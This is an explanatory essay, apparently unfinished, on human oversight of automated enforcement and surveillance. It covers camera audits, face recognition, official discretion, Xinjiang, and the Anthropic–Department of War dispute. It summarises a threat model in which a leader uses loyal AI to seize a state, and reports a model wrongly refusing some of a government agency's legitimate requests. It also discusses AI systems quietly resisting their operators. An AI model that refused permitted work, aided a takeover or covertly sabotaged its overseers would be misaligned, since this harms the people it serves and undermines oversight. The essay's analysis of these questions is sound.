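# Human oversight as a check on automated state enforcement and surveillance

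## How automated enforcement works and where people enter it

Automated enforcement uses sensors, databases and software to detect that someone may have broken a rule, identify that person, and start an investigation or a penalty. Police officers, inspectors and caseworkers have traditionally done this work. Traffic cameras are the most familiar example, but states also use software to select benefit claims for fraud checks, estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, compare faces in a street with a list of wanted people, and sift intercepted messages. Governments that adopt such systems usually promise human oversight, meaning that a person has the power to approve, change or stop what the system proposes or does. How effective this oversight is depends largely on where in the process that person is involved.

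*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) splits the process into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance ends when there is reason to think a crime may have happened, analysis ends with a verdict and a sentence, and action carries out the sentence. Dividing the process into five stages makes it easier to see where people enter it: collecting data, drawing inferences from it, choosing whom to pursue, acting against them, and hearing their appeal.

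### One car on a road in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria uses roadside cameras to catch drivers holding a phone and people travelling without a proper seatbelt. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), an audit by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), describes the program in enough detail to trace how it handles a single car.

Jenoptik, the contractor, parks a camera trailer beside the road, and the camera photographs every vehicle that passes. An officer there would see only some of the traffic and remember little of it. Victoria Police choose the site, which gives them discretion, the freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of American local ordinances, measures discretion by how far a citizen's exposure to enforcement depends on official choice rather than the citizen's own conduct. By that measure,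 police still have discretion over camera enforcement, because a driver holding a phone is exposed to the cameras only on roads that police have chosen. The recorded reasons for choosing those roads are sometimes poorly supported. Police marked 90% of the sites as having a crash history linked to distraction or seatbelts, but 15 of the 33 sites that auditors sampled had no accident records.

Software then scans the picture for a phone or a missing belt, without anyone looking at the individual car. It produces a flag, an output that singles out a person or case for attention. Systems in welfare and bail more often produce a score, a number or category that estimates the likelihood of something such as fraud or flight by a person, and someone has to choose the score that triggers a flag. Of every 1,000 vehicles, the camera software passes 147 to human reviewers. The system deletes the images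 of the other 853 without a reviewer seeing them, though the department in charge pulls some images to test the software's accuracy. Under the human-eyes theory, only a person who sees information can invade someone's privacy, so the people in those 853 cars have lost no privacy.

Several people review the flagged images at the selection step. One Jenoptik employee takes a first look at the image. A team leader checks that the camera session was valid, for instance that the trailer stood in the right place. Two employees then judge the image separately and have to agree. A team leader settles disagreements and sends doubtful cases to the police. Staff can also reject an unclear image, and the contractor gives the example of a wallet that looks like a phone. Seven of the 147 images get through. The reviewers see only images the software has flagged, so they cannot add any it missed.

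Victoria Police make the final decision and issue about six fines for every 1,000 vehicles (188,493 fines from 31.4 million vehicles over the 27 months to September 2025). Drivers receive a notice instead of talking to an officer at the roadside, and this may matter. An evaluator hired by the department found that the program does less to change an individual offender's behaviour than a fine from an officer or a court appearance. Software can also change what officers do on the street, as Joh (2022) argued in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, based on Chicago's experience with acoustic gunshot detection.

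A driver who disputes the fine can go to court, where the police bear the cost and risk of the case. VAGO sees this as an incentive for them to decide accurately in the first place. Court is also the first stage where anyone must hear the driver's side, since everyone earlier in the process has judged a photograph. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of someone who speeds to get a passenger to hospital. The sensor records the speed but not the reason for it. Appeals don't always end with a person's decision, though. In the system for calling balls and strikes that *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes, people take part but the algorithm makes the final decision.

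Queensland runs a similar program, but its software passes a much smaller share of its assessments on to people. It made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and left 2.7 million of them, or 1.3%, for human review, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* puts the resulting fines at 114,000. Even so, in both states roughly 4% of what the software flags ends in a fine, and people discard the rest.

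### Approving, watching and setting the rules

Human involvement in automated decisions is usually called "human in the loop", and *Humanwashing* (2026) objects, with some justification, that those who offer the phrase as reassurance seldom explain what the human does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by whether the system would produce its decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes through by default and the person can only step in to stop or change it, the person is on the loop. A compulsory sign-off therefore puts an official in the loop, however routine it is, while a short window for vetoing an automatic penalty puts the official on the loop, even if the desk and screen are the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also describes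 a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews totals.

Victoria's image reviewers and police are gates because no fine goes out without their approval. The department that runs the program is over the loop. It tracks the contractor against 21 performance indicators, and for some of these it took the contractor's figures without checking them. Darapaneni and colleagues expect people who approve each decision to rubber-stamp when volume is high, people who watch the system to become less vigilant, and people who review totals to notice harm to an individual late.

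A person whose approval is required may still exercise no judgement. Lawyers try to address this with the term "solely automated decision", which means a decision with legal or similar effect in which no person takes a meaningful part. Courts must decide how much a person has to do for their part to count as meaningful.

Institutional oversight, by contrast, is control by legislatures, courts, auditors and regulators over whether and how a state uses a system. In Victoria, for example, regulations require the department and its contractor to delete pictures that show no offence within six months. VAGO's audit found that Jenoptik's backups had been holding images for seven years, which a reviewer checking individual pictures would not have found. Jenoptik fixed this in February 2026 because of the audit.

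### Errors, refusals and lack of staff

People might restrain an enforcing state in three quite different ways, and arguments about oversight often slide between them.

Human reviewers catch errors. The reviewer who recognises the wallet has dismissed a false positive, meaning a person the system flagged by mistake. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. Error-catching assumes that there is a right answer and that the reviewer can find it, but two habits make it harder to find. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed.

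An official may also decline to act on a flag they think is correct, out of conscience or mercy. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), discusses Michael Lipsky's account of street-level bureaucrats, the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. Because policies are ambiguous and their goals conflict, these officials use discretion to fit the decision to the case.

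Reviewers need authority to refuse, though. Jenoptik's staff judge whether a picture shows an offence, but not whether the driver deserves a fine. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

Officials do not always use discretion mercifully. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, found that caseworkers typically used it only for households that would count as less vulnerable. Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, looked at records from a homelessness service and found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, which suggests that staff treat exceptions as a budget to be spent. A person whose case comes up on a Friday in the last month of the fiscal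 year may therefore be less likely to get one.

The remaining restraint is a shortage of officials, which limits enforcement regardless of anyone's judgement or character. Officials can't act against everybody, so they concentrate on what seems to matter most. Hartzog and colleagues point out that legislators wrote most laws with this limit in mind, or at least without imagining enforcement without it. In an earlier experiment, they calculated that a system that continuously sampled a car's speed and issued tickets accordingly could give an ordinary commuter more than 500 tickets in an hour's drive. Police never posted more than two cars a day along the same road, and on many days they posted none.

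These restraints can work against each other. Extra reviewers catch more errors, but they also let the state process more cases. Filtering software also increases the number of cases the state can process. In Victoria, it reduces the pictures people must check from 31.4 million to about 4.6 million, or some 5,600 a day, which an office can clear. If a reviewer must approve each penalty, a staff shortage leaves cases waiting and nobody pays in the meantime, but if reviewers can only veto penalties, the ones they don't reach go out unread.

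### Why most flags can be wrong

An example with invented numbers helps show how many errors human review catches. Suppose police scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to wanted people. The base rate, the share of people checked who are what the system is looking for, is then 0.02%. Suppose the system flags 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. A reviewer then looks at every flag, dismisses 70% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones.

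| | Wanted people | Everyone else | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 20 | 99,980 | |
| Flagged by the system | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| Kept by the reviewer | about 17 | about 30 | 36% |

Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, most of the flags are wrong, because the system scans 5,000 times as many ordinary passers-by as wanted people. The reviewer does a reasonably good job of removing false flags, but nearly two-thirds of the people who remain on the list should not be there. For 90% of the remaining flags to be correct, the reviewer would have to dismiss about 98% of the false ones while keeping nearly all of the true ones.

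The result depends heavily on the inputs. With 200 wanted people in the crowd instead of 20, 64% of the flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. The false-flag rate matters even more, and the reported figures in London have changed a great deal. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) studied live face recognition in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only eight of 42 matches, or 19% (Davies, 2019), which is close to the share of correct flags in the example. More recently, the Metropolitan Police has reported a false-alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, the expected number of false flags in the example drops from 100 to 0.3, and about 98% of flags are right without a reviewer.

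These are the force's own counts, and a log of alerts cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Even so, they are reason not to treat the 15% as a description of current police cameras. One entry in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers six hours in Ilford, in east London, on 6 January 2026. The cameras saw an estimated 18,285 faces, compared them with a watchlist of 16,843 people and raised 12 alerts, all correct. Police made seven arrests, dealt with two people in some other way and took no action over three. When alerts are this accurate, officers have few mistakes to catch, and the remaining limits on enforcement are their willingness to act on a correct match and the number of officers on the street.

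### Four views of the human reviewer

People who accept all of this still disagree about what human involvement achieves. Defenders of official discretion hold that the state is restrained when it must rely on people who can refuse to carry out its coercion. Those who would rather trust machines answer that software can intrude less than people do, because it can search information without any official seeing it and has no curiosity or grudges. Others worry that once it costs almost nothing to watch or penalise one more person, enforcement that used to reach a few will reach nearly everyone, however accurate the system and however careful its reviewers. Some critics think that human review itself does harm, because a reviewer who cannot change the outcome makes a bad system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame.

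## The view that officials who can refuse restrain the state

Defenders of official discretion often start from Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued that street-level officials in effect make policy, because a law reaches the public only through thousands of small decisions that no minister can watch. Because these officials are short of time, they delay some cases, rush others and drop a few. A government can order a crackdown, but how strictly officials enforce it on a particular street depends partly on what other work they have. Lipsky had little admiration for this, and much of the book concerns the shortcuts and stereotypes that overworked officials rely on.

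Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers hold power only as long as enough people obey them. A ruler who wants to lock up ten thousand opponents needs people to draw up the list, find the addresses, drive the vans and guard the doors. Any of these people can refuse outright, but more often they will do something safer, such as losing a file, warning a family or turning up late. The ruler can't tell in advance who will do this, and an order that soldiers openly ignore makes the ruler look weak to others who are deciding whether to obey. A cautious ruler therefore never gives some orders. If that is right, much of the restraint leaves no trace, and a count of known refusals will understate it.

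Software began replacing some of these people well before modern AI. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computer systems had taken over caseworkers' decisions on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Discretion moved to the people who designed the systems, a much smaller group.

### What loyal AI systems would remove

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They are concerned that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state.

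The argument begins with the observation that even dictators depend on others. Military power is spread across soldiers, government power across civil servants and economic power across workers. Advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace all of them with systems that answer to a single leader. A leader has to earn and keep people's loyalty, whereas developers could train AI systems to be loyal.

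According to the paper, this probably wouldn't happen by default, because there would be pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which is a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey presidential orders. Someone then has to decide what a robot should do when an order seems to conflict with the law, or when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. In a war or an emergency, the robots may go into service before anyone has settled this. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

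A leader with a personally loyal automated force could stage a coup without persuading soldiers to join. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop the rest from intervening. One explanation for why mature democracies rarely see military coups is that soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated force that obeyed one person would remove both reasons.

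The part of the argument about civilian officials applies more directly to surveillance and enforcement. Government employees can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or tell a journalist about it, but loyal software would not. States also have many legal powers that they seldom use fully because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them, perhaps only against opponents. Strikes would no longer put pressure on the leader if machines could do the strikers' work. Eventually the leader could replace even the people who had helped with the coup, who would then have no more leverage than anyone else.

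"AI-Enabled Coups," a paper Forethought published in April 2025, says that replacing the people who might refuse would require AI far more capable than any then available, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. AI has improved quickly since, but no state has yet replaced its police or infantry. The people who supply and repair machines can also refuse, and nobody knows how many of them a ruler would still need. The historical premise, that reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power, is easier to examine.

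### When soldiers and police have refused

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that they were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Part of this correlation probably exists because soldiers are quicker to abandon a government that already seems about to fall.

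Whether soldiers defect seems to depend heavily on how the ruler built the force. Eva Bellin, a political scientist who studies armies in the Arab world, argues that officers in an army with its own rules and career structure can imagine a future without the current ruler. This is harder for officers who owe their posts to family, sect or patronage. In 2011, Tunisia's army let President Ben Ali fall. In Syria, where members of Bashar al-Assad's Alawite minority held many senior posts, core units kept fighting for him. Rulers have long recruited guards for their loyalty, so a perfectly loyal machine would be an extreme version of what they already seek.

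The best-known refusal of 1989 was less clear-cut than people tend to remember. On 9 October, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had gathered police, soldiers and workers' militia to stop them, and many residents expected a massacre. Mary Elise Sarotte reconstructs the evening in *The Collapse* (2014). Some militia members had stayed away. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, broadcast over loudspeakers across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and told the forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked them.

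People at several levels hesitated, though no one in this account mutinied, and each hesitation made the next one easier. That fits the theory fairly well, which is mostly about hesitation. The account also suggests that the effect of automation would depend on whom it replaced. If machines had replaced only the men in the street, Hackenberg could still have held the machines back, but a force that took its orders directly from Berlin would not have needed him.

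Four months earlier in Beijing, Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, had refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His refusal did little to restrain the government, because his superiors put other officers in charge and the army went in, killing at least hundreds of people. A court martial later sent Xu to prison.

### Officials who went along

Many people who could have refused orders also chose not to. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged Germans, few of them committed Nazis, who shot Jews in occupied Poland. Before the first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Roughly a dozen of the 500 or so men stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting started, but Browning estimates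 that at least 80% of those ordered to shoot carried on. They killed about 1,500 people that day. The men who declined faced little worse than contempt from their comrades.

Historians still argue over whether conformity or hatred explains this better. The answer matters little to the theory of restraint, because either way the men had discretion, knew they had it and mostly used it to comply. Knowing that officials are free to depart from a rule is not enough to predict which way they will depart from it. The caseworkers in *Discretionary Trees*, who used their discretion mainly for less vulnerable households, are a very mild example of the same problem.

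Defenders can answer that a force in which one man in ten refuses is still harder to use than one in which nobody can. The Nazi leadership treated the strain on the shooters as a practical problem, and it was one reason for the move to gas vans and gas chambers, which needed fewer people to kill face to face. This is some evidence that reluctance made things harder for the leadership. But they found a way round it, and the killing went faster. Reluctance seems to restrain rulers most when it is widespread and visible, and when they have no other method or other people to turn to.

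### Xinjiang

In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the state used software to find people to detain, while officials did nearly everything else. From about 2017 the authorities held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, which the government described as vocational training centres. The police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people for investigation. It combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records with reports that officials typed in after visiting people's homes.

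Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it prompted officials to investigate behaviour such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours. None of these is a crime. After a flag, an officer visited the person's home, questioned them, looked through their phone and reported back. People were therefore involved between the flag and any detention in a camp, and some of them had the power to dismiss the flag.

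Internal papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the *China Cables* give an idea of how officials used the platform. One bulletin, covering a week in June 2017 in southern Xinjiang, reports how many people the platform had flagged and what officials did with them. They sent a large number to the camps. The bulletin reads like an office's report on clearing its caseload. Officials had to account for the people they had failed to find as well as those they had detained.

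At least one senior official released detainees. According to party documents that the *New York Times* published in 2019, Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, had built detention centres and spent heavily on security, but came to think that detaining so many people would damage the local economy and deepen resentment. He also worried about meeting economic targets and winning promotion. He quietly ordered the releases. The party removed and prosecuted him, and circulated his confession to other officials as a warning. Wang probably signed it under duress, so it isn't a reliable guide to his motives.

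Wang's releases fit the theory, including his mixed motives, and they show that one official with discretion can get people out of a camp. His punishment shows how a determined state responds. The state also used software to control its officials. Human Rights Watch found that the app assigned them tasks and scored how well they completed them, so their superiors could see who was falling behind. Lipsky's officials have discretion largely because nobody can watch them. A state that scores its officers can take away much of that discretion without replacing any of them, and without the advanced AI that Forethought has in mind.

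### Machines that refuse

If AI systems take over officials' work, one possible remedy is to build systems that can also refuse. A Forethought paper recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse requests that would help with a coup. It also recommends that control of military AI be split among several people, so that no single commander could direct enough of it to seize power, and that states buy from more than one developer.

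They acknowledge several difficulties. Lobbying and legal research are ordinary work, but they can also be steps towards a takeover that no single conversation would reveal. A leader could use AI to write a plausible legal justification for an illegal order. Armies may not want machines that second-guess a commander who insists that an order is lawful, and a leader determined to take power could try to have the safeguards removed.

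Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has adopted a version of this idea. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith give much the same history as Forethought. They write that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by fair means such as an election or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and how much the plan relies on secrecy. Helping anyone seize extreme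 and illegitimate control over society is on a short list of things Claude must never do.

The constitution also limits how Claude can refuse. Askell and Carlsmith rank support for human oversight of AI above ethics in general, because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values that people need to be able to correct. They add that this does not mean "blind obedience". Claude can decline a task openly, but it should not deceive the people in charge, sabotage the work or resist being stopped. Few people would want an AI system that secretly works against its operators, but these limits also rule out quiet resistance, such as losing a file or arriving late, which is how most reluctant officials have acted. Thousands of copies of one model will also probably respond to an order in similar ways, whereas thousands of police officers will disagree about it, so whoever trains the model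 makes something close to a single decision for every copy.

Refusals can also be wrong. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the refusals were later raised in court as an argument against the company.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the parts of the state that use force. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. American defence and intelligence agencies use a specialised version called Claude Gov. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene.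 The equivalent on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The order comes from a lawsuit over what happened after Anthropic itself refused. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

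On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused both demands, mainly objecting on weapons that current AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. On surveillance, he argued that the law has fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life at very little cost. Amodei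 supported foreign intelligence work and accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Department of War and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

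Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The evidence included an email that the Department's negotiator sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close". Lin also accepted that the Department was free to pick another supplier.

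The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It held that the Department had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

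On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By September, the Department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

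### Should a company overrule an elected government?

Hegseth replied to Anthropic that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. A company that can block lawful surveillance because it dislikes it could, on the same principle, block tax inspections or environmental enforcement, which people who welcomed the first refusal might not support. Soldiers' duty to refuse covers unlawful orders, whereas Anthropic was refusing uses that might well be lawful. Forethought's own analysis gives the objection some support, since it lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

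Thayer (2026) makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work. The Department's negotiator told the court that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission, in real time, whenever they needed an exception to one of its limits. That would be hard to defend if a commander really had to do it during an operation.

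The evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California makes this less alarming. Lin found nothing to show that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and the telephone call was about its offer to allow exceptions to those terms. Once the Department had a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. The two limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but it could not detect or stop an analyst who broke the old one.

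Lawfulness is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The executive branch usually makes the first judgement about whether its own secret programme is legal, and the law on buying personal data dates from when few agencies had the staff to make much use of such data. Congress could settle the question by requiring a warrant, which would answer the complaint about unelected executives far better than a contract clause would. Until it does, leaving the matter to elected government means in practice letting the executive branch decide.

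Anthropic's refusal has so far had roughly the same effect as Xu's in Beijing, though Xu suffered far more for his. Hegseth told the company that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and since January he has required an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. The state would be far more restrained if every leading developer also refused, but then a handful of executives really would be deciding what an elected government may do, and Hegseth's objection would be much harder to answer.

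## The view that machines can intrude less than people

Officials who can refuse an order can also pry for personal reasons, which software would not have. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) have used its databases to look up current and former partners, often enough that the agency had a word for it, LOVEINT, short for "love intelligence". In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to the Senate 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003, several of which came out only because the analyst confessed.

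Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this argument as part of a 2018 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. He worried about two opposite failures. Governments collect more data every year and get better at using it, which could make authoritarian rule easier. But weak surveillance could also be a disaster if some future technology let a few people kill very large numbers, as he thinks synthetic biology might within decades. People usually assume that reducing one danger increases the other.

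Garfinkel thinks that how much a search intrudes depends on the tools. A police officer with no equipment who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can either open it and see everything inside or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks, so the contents of other bags stay private.

For a bomb-sniffing dog to intrude less than a human search, it has to be accurate, because each false alarm leads an officer to open an innocent person's bag. The search also has to be visible. The owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks, so an officer can't easily lie about the result. The dog also needs a fixed purpose. It reacts to explosives, and an officer can't use it to look for private letters.

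Garfinkel was describing an ideal dog, and real dogs fall short. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and colleagues told the handlers of 18 dogs that there were drugs or explosives to find in rooms that contained neither. The teams reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, all of them false, so screening by a dog can reflect the handler's suspicions.

### What software could add

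Like the dog, software can screen information before officials see it. It can pass on only what someone needs to see, or first remove sensitive details, for instance by blurring faces in police body camera footage. Victoria's camera software, for example, discards most pictures without anyone seeing them.

Garfinkel also expects software to be easier to hold to account. It can automatically log who looked at what, whereas analysts have to be trusted to write it down. An auditor can examine one program that a whole police force uses instead of hundreds of officers who may each work differently. Its error rates are also easier to measure. American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, but hardly anyone knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are right. With face recognition, people can at least argue about how many false positives are too many.

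He accepts that AI is often a black box, but thinks the human brain is more of one. This argument was stronger in 2018, when he could suggest reading the source code. Reading a large language model's code reveals little about why it flagged one message and not another. However, an auditor can still run the same model on thousands of test cases, which would be impractical with a police officer.

Governments often refuse to publish their methods because people could then evade them. In response, Garfinkel draws on the computer scientist Joshua Kroll's work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency could commit to a rule in advance by publishing a sort of digital seal, and then prove for each decision that it had applied that rule, without showing the rule to outsiders. The proof would not show that the rule was good or that the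 information the agency used was true.

### Finding one name on three lists

Garfinkel claims that police can analyse data without collecting it. If someone robs three banks, the police may want to know whose phone was near all of them. They usually collect every number that the nearby phone masts logged and look for repeats. When the FBI did this after a series of robberies in Arizona and Colorado, it received more than 150,000 numbers.

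Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum showed in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014) how to extract only the phones that recur across mast records, using a form of private set intersection. A simplified version has three mast operators, A, B and C, and a code number for each phone.

Operator A chooses the secret number 3, B chooses 5 and C chooses 7. To scramble a code, an operator raises it to the power of the secret number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Ben's code is 2, so A turns it into 2³ = 8. The operators then pass the lists round until all three have scrambled every entry, and they shuffle the results. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, because raising a number to the powers 3, 5 and 7 in any order is the same as raising it to the power 105. Ben's code therefore ends up as 18 whichever list it started on.

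| Mast | Phones logged (code) | Ben's code at each step | List the police see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana (3), Ben (2), Chloe (5), Dev (6) | 2 → 8 → 16 → 18 | 12, 15, 16, 18 |
| B | Ben (2), Emil (7), Fay (10) | 2 → 9 → 4 → 18 | 17, 18, 19 |
| C | Ben (2), Chloe (5), Gus (11) | 2 → 13 → 12 → 18 | 14, 15, 18 |

Only 18 appears on all three lists. The operators unscramble that one entry together and give the police Ben's number. The police can tell that someone was near two of the banks, because 15 appears twice, but not that it was Chloe. They learn nothing about the other five people except how many there were. Anyone could break the scrambling in this example by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also rely on the operators not to pool their secrets.

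Ben may be a courier who delivers to all three banks. The same comparison would also work as well on lists of phones at three protests, so someone still has to decide which lists the police may compare.

Tax offices could use a related method to catch VAT fraud by comparing one company's record of a purchase with another's record of the sale and reporting only the mismatches. Garfinkel believed that Estonia had already used it. The 2015 paper behind the example, by Bogdanov and colleagues, describes a prototype that the Estonian tax board evaluated.

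### Whether an unseen scan is a search

In most surveillance, the government or a company holds readable records and scans them with software, without using cryptography like this. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and police usually need a judge's warrant before they search. If a scan that nobody sees doesn't count as a search, the government could scan everyone's messages without a warrant.

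Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended this view in the *Washington Post* in December 2005, days after the press revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping Americans without warrants. He argued that a computer's sifting can't invade anyone's privacy because a computer isn't sentient, and that the sifting keeps most messages from reaching an intelligence officer. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has also argued that reading by machines invades privacy less than reading by people.

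In *The Fourth Amendment in the Information Age*, Robert Litt (2016), the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, proposed that courts weigh the actual harm to a person against the government's interest, instead of asking whether that person could reasonably expect privacy. He argued that a computer causes no actual harm by scanning a message that no official sees, and that officials see only a minute fraction of the messages scanned.

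Cindy Cohn, who ran the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation and was suing the NSA over its scanning of internet traffic, named this the "human-eyes" theory. Cohn (2016) replied in *Protecting the Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* that people change their behaviour when they know a government is scanning everything, whether a person or a machine does the reading. Advocacy groups told a court that fewer people called their helplines after the NSA's collection of telephone records became public. This is a serious problem for Posner's argument because the harm comes from what people believe might happen to them, and it doesn't matter to them that the computer isn't sentient.

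She also doubted that computers intrude less than people. Computers examine every word, which no official has time to do, and they are worse at judging context. One mistake can affect a very large number of people. A coding error once made an NSA search aimed at foreigners return everyone in the 202 area code, which covers Washington, D.C.

Cohn thinks Litt's theory also leaves out seizure. The government takes control of a message when it copies it from a cable, and under the federal wiretap statute an interception happens when a device acquires the message, not when someone reads it. Courts have tolerated sniffer dogs because they reveal only whether something illegal is present, but the NSA was searching for messages that mentioned a foreign target, and mentioning someone in an email is legal. The agency stopped that kind of search in 2017.

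Courts haven't consistently accepted the theory either. Cohn cites *United States v. Crist*, in which a court held that using a program to scan a whole hard drive for known illegal files was a search, even though a person would look only if the program found a match.

### Measuring a search by what it reveals

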